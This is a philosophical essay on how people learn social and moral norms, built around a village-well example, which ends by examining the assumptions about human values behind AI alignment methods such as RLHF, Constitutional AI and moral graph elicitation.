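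According to the "size principle", if all the examples you have seen fit a narrow category, that category is more likely to be the right one than a broad category, which would probably have produced more varied examples. A child who hears "dog" three times, each time for a Dalmatian, has some reason to think that "dog" means Dalmatian.

Suppose people in a village take turns at the well, the mill and the bread oven. At each place there are four ways to get ahead unfairly: stepping in front of someone, reaching past them, sending a child ahead, or claiming a place that nobody held for you. A girl who follows her mother around wonders whether the rule against these acts is narrow, applying only at the well and covering 4 kinds of act, or broad, applying at all three places and covering 12. At first she gives the narrow rule a probability of 0.2 and the broad rule 0.8. Then she sees three scoldings,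 all at the well.

If every kind of breach is equally common, the chance that a given scolding is for the particular kind of act she saw is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the broad one. Each scolding is therefore three times as likely under the narrow rule, and three of them together are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely. The odds in favour of the narrow rule were 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4, and are now 27 to 4, so its probability is 27/31, or about 0.87. It would have been 0.43 after one scolding and 0.69 after two.

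The calculation assumes that she could have seen scoldings anywhere. A traveller who spends the whole month on the bench by the well can't draw the same conclusion. She would see scoldings only at the well whether the rule was narrow or broad, so they give her no evidence about the mill, and if she started at 0.2, she should stay at 0.2. Learners who ignore how they got their examples will think that rules are narrower than they are.

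Nichols uses the size principle to explain why people often think it worse to do harm than to let it happen. "Don't spill the water" could forbid only spilling it, or also letting it spill. The size principle favors the first rule because it is narrower and most of the scoldings a child hears are for things that someone did. In experiments testing this, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), people learned an unfamiliar rule from examples of someone causing a certain outcome. They applied it to other acts that caused such outcomes, but not to a person who failed to prevent one.

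Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that people needed only one example to conclude that the rule was only about acts, which is more than the size principle can easily explain. In the calculation above, the girl still thinks the broad rule more likely after one scolding. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned from many earlier rules that rules are usually about acts, and so expect this of a new one. In the same way, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found each bag all one colour needs to see only one marble from the next bag to guess the colour of the rest. But an inborn bias would produce the same result, so this experiment doesn't show whether the bias is learned or innate.

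In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the account to other beliefs about norms, including the belief that some hold universally and others only for a certain group. That could explain part of what Turiel found without supposing that children are born with separate categories for morals and manners. The account does not explain where the candidate rules come from, since the girl could compare a narrow rule with a broad one only because she had already thought of both.

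The calculation also works the same way whether the rule is good or bad. If the girl sees the villagers turn three people away from the well, and all three belong to the same family, she should conclude that the ban covers that family and not strangers in general. Her reasoning would be sound even if the ban were unjust, and she would know more precisely whom to turn away.

### Knowing a rule and caring about it

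Much of this is good evidence of descriptive learning, which is finding out what other people value or expect. Children can do this quickly outside the game of daxing, too. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) found that after a brief exposure to an unfamiliar setting, children worked out how generous people there were and adjusted their own behaviour to match. Children may attend more to what people do than to what they seem to approve of. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, young children followed what a group did more than how it reacted. If the villagers scolded queue-jumpers but also jumped queues themselves, their children would probably learn to jump queues.

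It is harder to show that children come to hold the values themselves. A child who waits her turn may only want to avoid a scolding. *The emergence of human prosociality* suggests that enforcing a norm when you have nothing to gain is better evidence of commitment than following it, and the children who corrected Max had nothing to gain. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to choose things for a tea party. The children gave up their own choice more often when someone told them what people are supposed to use than when the person only mentioned a preference. This was true even when the person was another child, so the children weren't simply obeying adults.

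People can set aside what they want to follow a norm without coming to want what the norm requires. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes a study in which German children aged six to nine were more likely to share when told to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wished. They knew the norm and could act on it, but it had not fully become their own preference. The article also notes that differences in generosity between societies begin to widen when children are between about seven and ten. We would expect this if adopting a community's values takes much longer than learning its rules.

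None of these experiments shows normative learning, which is learning what really is valuable or what ought to be done. Turiel's children come closest when they say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Most of us think they are right, but because of our own views about hitting, not because of anything the experiment measured. In the junk experiment, the children who objected to what the puppet did were wrong, because there was no proper way to drag a piece of bark across a table.

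## Can anyone learn what ought to be done by observing what is done?

The children who objected to how the puppet dragged the bark had watched what one woman did and concluded that everyone should do it her way. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers make a similar move, describing how things are and then suddenly saying how things ought to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other.

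Philosophers usually take Hume to mean that purely descriptive statements never entail an evaluative one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains the appeal of this view. Evaluative statements can condemn, commend or instruct, and descriptive statements can't, so an evaluative conclusion would contain something the premises lack. Suppose the traveller on the bench writes down everything that happens at the well for a month, including who arrived when and who scolded whom. She can infer a lot about the village from her notes, but to infer that latecomers ought to wait, she needs a further premise, such as that people should follow local rules about taking turns, and adding more entries won't provide it.

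Constructivists can accept this. They think facts about people make claims about value true, but they need not think those claims follow logically from the facts. "There is water in the bucket" doesn't logically entail "there is H2O in the bucket", even though water is H2O. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can't learn what the water consists of by looking into the bucket. Similarly, the traveller needs to know which facts about people matter, and in what way, before she can work out from her notebook what anyone ought to do.

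### From a promise to an "ought"

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to show that the gap can be crossed. His argument has five steps:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds two premises to get from step 1 to step 2. One is that anyone who says these words in certain conditions makes a promise, which he considers a fact about English. The other is that the conditions hold: Jones and Smith are conscious, both speak English, and Jones is serious and isn't acting in a play. Step 3 follows because promising is, by definition, undertaking an obligation, which is what distinguishes it from merely stating an intention.

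Step 4 follows because, other things being equal, someone who has placed himself under an obligation is under one. The qualification is needed because Smith might have released him from it. Step 5 follows because, other things being equal, people ought to do what they are under an obligation to do. Searle thinks both principles are true by definition.

Searle argues that "other things being equal" need not hide a value judgement, because the condition holds unless someone can give a reason why Jones should not pay, and often nobody can. If that doesn't convince us, we can move the phrase into the conclusion, since "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought" statement.

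The conclusion is that Jones ought to pay regardless of what he wants, not just that he ought to pay if he wants people to trust him. Searle also states the argument in the third person, so the traveller could apply it to people she is only watching. When she hears a villager promise to fetch a neighbour's water, she could apparently work out from the bench that the villager ought to fetch it.

### Joining the promising game

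R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who thought that moral judgements are a kind of prescription, replied to Searle in *The Promising Game* (1964). He argues that anyone who draws Searle's conclusion in earnest has already accepted the institution of promising, and that accepting it is an evaluation. Promising exists only because people follow a rule that those who say certain words must do what they said. If we merely report that English speakers follow this rule, we can conclude only that they regard Jones as obliged. We have to endorse the rule to conclude that he really is obliged.

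Searle replies that critics like Hare confuse two questions. We can ask from outside the institution of promising whether people should have it at all. But he thinks that asking within it whether people ought to keep their promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. Rawls had similarly distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it.

An argument of the same form about the ban suggests that this isn't enough. Suppose the villagers call anyone born into the excluded family "barred", and define being barred as being under an obligation to stay away from the well. A daughter of the family is barred, so she is under an obligation to stay away, so other things being equal she ought to stay away. Searle could object that Jones did something to bind himself and the daughter didn't. Most of us would agree that this difference matters a great deal.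 But the view that people should be bound only by what they choose to do is a moral view about institutions, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "barred".

Searle also considers an anthropologist who works through the five steps but means only that Jones did what these people call promising, and that according to them he ought to pay. Searle rightly replies that you can turn any argument into reported speech without making the original invalid. But the traveller's notebook supports only the reported version, and she has to decide whether to assert the original herself.

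Critics of Searle's argument disagree about where it goes wrong. Sikora (1975) accepts that a promise implies at least a prima facie obligation, but denies that purely factual grounds can settle whether someone has made a promise. Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, concentrate on the last two steps. *The Varieties of Normativity* grants much of the argument but concludes that it tells us about the meaning of "promise", not about moral obligation. It also quotes Searle's admission that he has left open whether the institution is "good or evil". Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, maintain that his argument was less of a disaster than people sometimes claim. Hare's objection seems to deserve more weight than the others because it explains why the argument is so convincing to people who already keep their promises.

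Manne and Maclure can accept the derivation almost as it stands, since they think practices can give people reasons directly, but they must then explain why the argument about the daughter fails. Street can accept the derivation's conclusion if Jones's own values commit him to keeping his word. She needs an extra premise describing what Jones values, so she too goes from an "is" to an "ought", but she relies on her theory of reasons instead of the meaning of a word. Scanlon agrees that Jones ought to pay, but only because of a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and that principle is itself evaluative. Korsgaard would let Jones question the institution's authority over him, and would say that its rules bind him only if he can endorse them on reflection.

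### Many rules for the same behaviour

So far we have assumed that the traveller can see which rules the villagers follow. An example from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, retold in McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), makes even this look difficult. A man has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. He does it perfectly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted the rule we had in mind, but it also fitted the rule of adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that.

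The American philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. Kripke's Wittgenstein argues that no fact about you, including what went through your mind, shows that you meant addition. We say that people mean addition when their answers agree with everyone else's.

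What the traveller saw on thirty mornings at the well fits the rule that people draw water in order of arrival. It also fits the rule that they draw in order of arrival until midsummer and oldest first after that. The traveller will sensibly guess that the simpler rule is right, much as the girl who saw three scoldings could compare a narrow rule with a broad one.

But Robert Brandom points out that finding a regularity isn't the same as finding a standard. If a man pushes in on the thirty-first morning, he breaks the pattern of queuing, but he fits another pattern, in which people queue for thirty mornings and then push in. A list of what people did doesn't show which pattern he should have followed. Nor does the others' scolding establish that he made a mistake, because scolding is also behaviour that fits many patterns, and people sometimes scold the wrong person. Brandom concludes that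 we can't explain correctness in terms of regularities alone, and have to start with people who already treat one another as answerable for what they do.

### The villager who wants nothing

Preferring simple explanations helps the traveller guess what the villagers will do next, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it doesn't help her find out what they want. They suppose that an observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so that watching longer would add nothing. To explain this behaviour, the observer needs to know how much the person values each action in each situation (which they call a reward function) and how the person gets from those values to a choice (a planner).

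The planner matters because people don't always do what serves their aims. If we assume nothing about it, any values fit any behaviour, because we can always pair those values with a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of them.

A villager at the well provides a small example. When someone is ahead of him, he can wait or push in, and he waits. When nobody is ahead, he can draw water or stand idle, and he draws. Three explanations fit equally well:

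| Explanation | Waiting | Pushing in | Drawing | Standing idle | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to take turns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest value |
| He hates taking turns | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest value |
| He wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Waits and draws regardless of value |

The second villager is perfectly irrational and always does what he likes least. This is absurd, but he always acts as the first villager would, so the traveller could never tell by observation which of them she is watching.

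We would normally dismiss the absurd explanations because they seem more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could state it. Any explanation that fits must be enough to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The three in the table are barely longer than that. We can also reverse both the values and the way of choosing in any explanation, however sensible, by adding little more than two minus signs to the program. So we can't use simplicity to tell a man's values from their exact opposite.

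A realistic account of a person is probably longer than any of these, because it has to include that person's particular mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their values would have to say how far each price was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer but don't prove it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account takes a single character.

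Their example of a woman playing poker is less far-fetched than that of the villager who always does what he likes least. Alice has an excellent hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even better. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and is judging by the cards, which make it unlikely that he can beat her. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he will. Calling is reasonable in both cases, though she wants to win the hand in the first and lose it in the second. We might learn which she wants by watching her on other evenings, but only by making many assumptions about how people usually behave.

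Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they include a view about what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share such assumptions, since we often agree about what others want. They also think we can't have learned these assumptions just by observing.

The traveller at the well can't tell what the villager disapproves of just by watching whom he scolds, because he might hate scolding queue-jumpers and do it for that very reason. To rule this out, she has to assume that people usually scold others for things they disapprove of. She can then conclude that he disapproves of pushing in and reject the other two explanations. The assumption is reasonable but not always true. As we have seen, punishment can keep any rule going, so a villager who hates the ban on pushing in might scold someone for breaking it because he is afraid of the neighbours.

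Even if the assumption is true, she can learn from it only what he disapproves of. To learn what he ought to do, she would need another assumption, perhaps that whatever the villagers disapprove of is wrong. She would then reach the right answer about the queue, but she would also conclude that the family ought to go thirsty.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem. The comparison is useful but a little loose, since Hume's problem is about getting from facts to what ought to be done, and what a person wants is itself a fact. One gap lies between what people do and what they value, and another between what they value and what they ought to do. Street's theory is meant to close the second gap, but someone who accepts it still has to infer what people value from what they do.

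### Seeing what a situation calls for

People learn to be kind without collecting observations and adding premises. McDowell, following Aristotle, thinks a good upbringing trains a person to notice what a situation requires. A kind person can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness, and she acts for that reason. McDowell compares this ability to perception and thinks it gives her knowledge.

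Nobody could write this knowledge down as a set of rules. Suppose an old man arrives at the well last, shaking with fever, and the woman at the front steps back to let him draw. The next day she doesn't step back for a healthy young man who says he is tired. She might try to state a rule about illness, but someone who applied it mechanically would eventually do something she could see was wrong. She also has to know when the situation calls for respecting one person's right to go first rather than being kind to another who will be upset. This is why McDowell thinks nobody can fully have one virtue without the others.

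McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons on both sides. If the man ahead turns away to load his donkey, another villager might see a chance to slip in and decide, on balance, not to take it. McDowell would call this self-control. The virtuous villager doesn't see the opportunity as a reason at all, because the fact that it is the man's turn "silences" it.

Critics object that we learn how the world is through perception, whereas being moved to act depends on our desires. They would divide the kind woman's knowledge into a plain fact, that the old man is ill, and a general principle she has decided to live by. McDowell replies that they can't make this division if there is no principle to state. Wittgenstein's example is meant to remove the suspicion that there must be one. Even when someone is adding 2, we have no evidence of a mechanism inside him that guarantees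 he will go on as we would. We still trust him to, and McDowell sees no reason to set a higher standard for kindness than for arithmetic.

This is a convincing account of how people learn virtues. But McDowell starts with kindness because hardly anyone doubts that it is a virtue. The village elders are as much of a problem for him as for LeBar, since their upbringing trained them too. When a daughter of the banned family comes up the path, they see at once that someone should stop her, without weighing her thirst against anything.

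### Learning the word "cruel"

Something similar is true of many moral words. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as *cruel*, *brave* and *treacherous* "thick", because they both describe what someone did and evaluate it. *Wrong* and *good* are "thin" by comparison. Someone who knows that an act was cruel knows quite a lot about what happened and has some idea of whether to act that way.

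The English philosopher Philippa Foot used such concepts to argue against Hume's gap. She thought that if someone causes offence by showing a lack of respect, we can't consistently deny that he was rude, and that to call him rude is to criticise him. Hare replied with a parallel argument about slurs, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could have used words like "blasphemous" and "lewd" instead. People who reject the values behind these words don't have to accept the words just because the descriptions fit, since they can describe the same behaviour neutrally. Foot answered that a dried plum is still a prune, even if you hate the word "prune" and won't use it.

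In a later paper, McDowell argues from how we learn to use such words. An outsider with no idea what people see in chastity could list everything they have called "chaste" so far. But she probably couldn't predict what they would say about a new case, because the items on her list have nothing in common that she could describe without sharing their point of view. If "chaste" were just a neutral description with approval added, she should be able to learn the description and ignore the approval. On this account, a child learns what "cruel" means by living among people who mind cruelty, and an observer who only records how they use the word will struggle to learn it.

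According to the encyclopedia, Williams thought that an anthropologist has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of the words she is studying. But imagining a point of view doesn't require accepting it. Suppose the villagers call the banned family "tainted", along with anything they have touched. After a year, the traveller might use the word as fluently as anyone, and know without asking whether it applies to a borrowed rope. She would have learned something she couldn't have learned from a list, but she wouldn't have learned that anyone should avoid the rope.

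### Learning from experience

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks people can learn about morality without simply absorbing what a community teaches. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) sets aside the question of which moral theory is true and lists features that most moral theories expect of moral thinking. They expect it to be impartial, general and consistent, to rely on no one's special authority, to guide what people do, and to treat harm and benefit to anyone affected as important in themselves.

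Railton argues that ordinary learning can produce judgements with these features. Learners form expectations and revise them when they turn out to be wrong. A rat that has explored a maze builds a map of it, and can represent short cuts it has never taken. Railton thinks children build similar maps of other people. It helps a child to know how someone treats everyone, not only how they treat her, because a person who has favourites may change them. To predict what people will do, she also has to represent what is good or bad for them from their point of view.

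Some of Railton's evidence comes from an experiment in which babies watched puppets help or hinder another puppet trying to climb a hill, and seemed to prefer the helper. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues later repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found no such preference. Railton's argument doesn't depend on that experiment alone, but the later result is a reason for caution about how early this learning begins.

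If he is right, a village child who watches the family could learn something her neighbours never meant to teach her. She sees the daughter carry water from the river, imagines how heavy the bucket is, and feels some of what she would feel in the daughter's place. This can trouble her whether or not anyone else approves.

It is less clear what would correct a child who doesn't mind. Like the villager whom a summer without the ban could not prove wrong, she may have no expectation that turns out wrong. Her indifference is a moral failing by Railton's list, which includes concern for everyone affected. Most of us would accept that item, but as a moral standard, not as something she could discover from her wrong predictions.

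Greene (2017) is also less optimistic than Railton about what people learn, and argues that even sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions. He distinguishes learning that builds a model of what causes what from learning that just attaches good or bad feelings to actions based on how they turned out before. A villager whose parents scolded him whenever he spoke to the family may feel uneasy near them all his life, even after forgetting why. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* similarly concludes that philosophers who rely on their intuitions still need to give reasons to trust them, however sophisticated the learning that produced them.

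### Taking a frown on trust

Much of what a village child learns about right and wrong comes from other people's reactions. A frown gives her a verdict without reasons, much like what philosophers call pure moral testimony. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) asks whether you could decide if eating meat is wrong by asking a friend and simply believing her. It seems fine to trust your friend about whether animals can suffer. But many philosophers find it odd to leave the moral question to her, even if she is right and you would gain knowledge by believing her.

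Hills thinks this is because we want to understand why something is wrong as well as know that it is. Someone who understands this can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out the answer from the reasons, both in this case and in similar ones. She needs practice to develop these abilities and can't acquire them just by being told the answer. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but in Hills's view his action lacks moral worth, because he isn't responding to what makes it right.

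Children are an exception, and so are adults with good reason to distrust their own judgement. In an example from Karen Jones, a man called Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. He would do better to believe the women who point it out to him, even when he can't see it himself. A villager who has begun to doubt the ban is in a similar position and should probably believe the family about what is insulting.

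Other philosophers doubt that there is much to explain. Paulina Sliwa thinks that trusting moral testimony seems odd only because the usual examples involve people who don't know something basic, such as that killing innocent people is wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion by comparing moral deference to deferring to someone no better placed to know than you are. Sarah McGrath, who made the puzzle well known, had defended the view that people can get moral knowledge from others, and McGrath (2014) defended direct observation as another source. *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (McGrath 2026) replies to Sliwa and to Timothy Williamson, who considers the suspicion a parochial preference for autonomy. It argues that people who merely defer can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and tests the idea on cases with an artificial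 adviser.

Hills and McGrath are persuasive about what deference leaves out, but deference has a more basic problem in the village. A child who trusts her neighbours will get a true belief about the queue and a false one about the ban. The agreement of 195 people doesn't help much, because they all learned from one another. She would do better to ask them why they follow each practice. They can give reasons for the queue that she could also apply at the mill or the bread oven. When they explain the ban, they will talk about a feud that ended before she was born, and she may notice that nobody treats any other family this way.

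### Watching and taking part

If the traveller on the bench judges what she sees by her own values, she is applying what she already believes, not learning from the village. If she joins the queue and lets the villagers correct her, her values may change. Hume's gap is then less of an obstacle, because she isn't trying to derive an "ought" from descriptions alone. When she tells a child that it isn't his turn, she is making that judgment herself, not just reporting the villagers' view as the anthropologist does.

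Taking part also helps with the other problems, though it doesn't remove them. She can ask what a scolding was for, or try something and see whether people object. Her evidence is still finite, and a sincere answer is still behaviour she has to interpret. But she now interprets it the way everyone else there does, assuming that people more or less mean what they say. Hills and Greene's worry applies to her more than it did on the bench, because she has begun to trust frowns and to feel uneasy about things for reasons she couldn't give.

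Suppose she has learned the villagers' word for "cruel" by hearing them scold boys who torment a dog. She then sees them send the banned family's daughter away with an empty bucket, and thinks this is cruel too. Every villager disagrees. If a word applies correctly to whatever the community is inclined to apply it to, she has misused it. McGinn explains that McDowell rejects this view of correctness, which he thinks would destroy the idea of meaning anything by a word. If McDowell is right, she may have understood "cruel" better than the people who taught it to her, and what they taught her may have let her recognize a cruelty that they don't.

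They also taught her "tainted", and she could extend that word to new cases just as easily. One morning she might look at the daughter's bucket and feel, in the same way, that she simply sees it is tainted. If someone asks why she trusts one word and not the other, she can point out that the girl is thirsty. That is a good answer, but she will have trouble proving that it is good to a villager who knows the girl is thirsty and doesn't care.

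## What do AI alignment methods assume human values to be?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. The most common methods rely on people's reactions, much as the traveller relied on frowns. Developers can use these methods without saying what values are, but every method has the system learn from certain facts about people, and this limits what it could learn at the well.

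### Learning from pairs of answers

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the most popular alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show people, usually paid workers, two answers a chatbot might give and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a "reward model", a separate program that gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons instead, guided by a short list of written principles.

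The workers give choices and the reward model has to produce scores, so developers need a rule connecting the two. They often use the Bradley-Terry model, which Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, also adopt. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that someone prefers the first is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

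where exp(a) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as a rises above b. Training means finding the scores that make the workers' actual choices as likely as possible.

Suppose 60% of the workers come from a community that always prefers answer A, and 40% from one that always prefers answer B. If they all make the same number of comparisons, A wins 60% of the time. The best-fitting gap between the scores satisfies exp(gap) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so it is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A system that only maximises the score will then give answer A to everyone, including the people who always prefer B. The scores would be the same if all the workers came from one community of nearly indifferent people who each picked A six times in ten, so nobody could tell from the scores alone whether people were deeply divided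 or mildly preferred A.

Suppose all 200 villagers compare two answers to the question of whether the banned family's daughter may draw water, and only the five members of her family choose "yes". The reward model would learn to score "no" higher by ln(195/5), or about 3.66. Each choice counts once, so her thirst matters no more than a neighbour's wish for a shorter queue. This is accurate descriptive learning, because the villagers do value keeping her away. The model would learn the queueing rule in the same way, and its scores would not show that one rule is worse than the other.

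Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to avoid the averaging by learning several sets of values, because they argue that a single set misrepresents a diverse society. They assume that people roughly agree on how well each option serves each value but give the values different weights. For example, two passengers might agree about which train is cheaper and which is more comfortable but still choose differently. Their program sorts people with similar weights into groups. Using fewer groups makes the description simpler but less faithful to each person, so the program looks for a compromise. They test it on real data about train journeys.

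This is a clear improvement when each community can have the answer it prefers. But the villagers and the family want to use the same well, and a more faithful account of both groups' values isn't enough to decide whose should prevail.

### What 94 papers took for granted

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers published from 2016 to 2024 to find out what alignment researchers think values are. They started from four heavily cited papers and found 576 others that cite them. From these they kept papers centrally concerned with value alignment, favouring the most cited. Two annotators then scored each paper on questions such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as fixed.

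They report that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. Most (82%) use preferences to stand in for values, while 9% base values on principles. In 91%, the researchers don't say which group's values they mean. And 53% treat values as static, though some of these acknowledge that values change.

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. The annotators agreed 85.5% of the time about whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, and 75% about whether it defines them. They agreed only 51% of the time about whether it treats values as static, so the figure of 53% is very weak evidence. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but their figures for the individual questions average about 70%.

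The four starting papers probably affected the results too. All of them helped establish training on human preferences, so we expect researchers who cite them to use preferences more than others do.

Smart and colleagues conclude that the field is committed to a theory from economics in which values are individual and static, and people try to maximise them. That seems too strong. A researcher can use preferences as evidence of values without thinking that values are preferences, just as a doctor can use a patient's temperature as evidence of an infection without thinking that infections are temperatures. In one of the starting papers, Long Ouyang and colleagues say that their method matches a chatbot to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not to human values more broadly. But even with this modest claim, the chatbot's users still have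 to hope that those workers' preferences are good evidence of what matters.

### Fair principles without moral agreement

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) explained why preferences might not be the right target for alignment, before chatbots came into wide use. People prefer things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others. They also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. The daughter may have walked to the river for so long that she would ask a helpful machine for a lighter bucket and not think to ask for the well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it is also hard to infer people's preferences from their behavior without controversial assumptions about how rational they are. A machine that served the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well would avoid some mistakes, but those preferences could still be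 cruel.

Gabriel concludes that AI should follow moral principles. In practice, he says, it would have to follow somebody's beliefs about value, since nobody can connect a machine to value itself. Even if a philosopher found the true moral theory, reason and evidence would probably not persuade everyone, and building the theory into powerful machines would impose it on people who disagreed. He therefore wants to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and suggests three ways to look for them.

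One approach is to look for principles that people already share, though perhaps for different reasons. Gabriel's best candidate is human rights, which have supporters in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But people agree more about rights not to be harmed than about rights to be helped, and human rights mainly concern how states treat individuals. Agreement can also be superficial. Other researchers compared 84 codes of ethics for AI and found the same few principles in many of them, including fairness and transparency, but substantial disagreement about what these meant. Companies wrote more of the codes than any other kind of author, and Africa and South America had little part in them.

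Another approach is to ask which principles for AI people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and might also want humans to keep some control over it and the worst-off to benefit most from it. He admits that the answer depends on the kind of AI, since we would want different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs hospitals.

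The remaining suggestion is to combine people's actual views by voting or some other rule. But individuals' views are often inconsistent, and the economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one condition that seems very reasonable.

Gabriel makes a good case for setting aside the dispute about what makes moral claims true. But he can't set aside morality itself, because he starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which the village elders reject. He also says that AI shouldn't serve an oppressive practice just because a society widely supports it. Most of us agree, but then at least one moral judgement has to guide the AI whether or not the people around it accept it. Like Rawls's later work, his view suits only people who already want to treat one another fairly.

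### Asking people what they attend to

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised the "preferentist" approach. According to Smart and colleagues' summary, this approach assumes that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI to preferences is a sound way to make it safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want researchers to study how people evaluate and question their own preferences. The obvious objection is that a worker can state a preference in seconds, and any replacement for preferences would have to be collected from a great many people.

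In their alignment method, moral graph elicitation, Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor and define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you need it to be open and quiet enough for a proper conversation. Only the second criterion reflects what you care about.

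A chatbot interviews each person about a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about whether to have an abortion. If the person answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks what they would pay attention to when making a choice like that, or about a time they acted on the value. Someone who begins with a religious rule might end up saying that the girl should talk to people she trusts who have more life experience. The chatbot writes this up as a "values card", which the person can edit.

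Participants then read short stories about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. If most of them say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second, for that kind of situation. To find the best values in the resulting "moral graph", the researchers use PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, the votes for A also count towards D.

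They tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics, and three deliberately divisive requests. The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows. 89% of participants said their own value had ended up in a fair place, even though most people's values hadn't come top. Among women who had considered an abortion, the most commonly expressed value was one the researchers call "informed autonomy", which rose in the ranking as more people took part. This is encouraging, because nobody had told the program to give these women extra weight.

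The results show that people liked the process, but are weaker evidence that it found wise values. GPT-4, the language model that ran the interviews, also wrote the stories, following instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They had tested the method only in the United States and had not yet trained a chatbot on the graph.

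In the village, the method might do some good before anyone voted. After a few questions, a man who says "keep them out" might find that he cares about keeping the water clean and standing by his neighbours, neither of which requires the ban. But he might also say that attending to whether a person is tainted is part of living well, which fits the definition of a value. If the villagers then read a story about a young man who shared his rope with the family until he came to see the taint, most of them would say he had grown wiser.

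### Giving values a structure

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that aligning AI systems isn't enough if the institutions that use them pursue something else. For example, a person opens an app because she wants to feel close to her friends. The app records how long she stays, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The app may serve the company's aims well, and the company its investors' aims, but none of them measures whether she feels closer to her friends.

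Some critics think part of the problem is representing values as a list of preferences. Such a list can record that someone spent an hour on something, but not whether she enjoyed it or couldn't stop. It also leaves out people's reasons, so when most people in a society stop accepting slavery, the list shows that their rankings changed but not why.

Edelman and colleagues are almost as critical of writing values down as plain text, which is how they classify Constitutional AI. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help her pass by giving the answers, help her learn by refusing, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to her. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which is right. This complaint is fair for short lists but less so for written principles in general, because people can also write down why a principle matters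 and when it gives way to another. Edelman and colleagues accept that law, which is also written down, has procedures for interpreting it.

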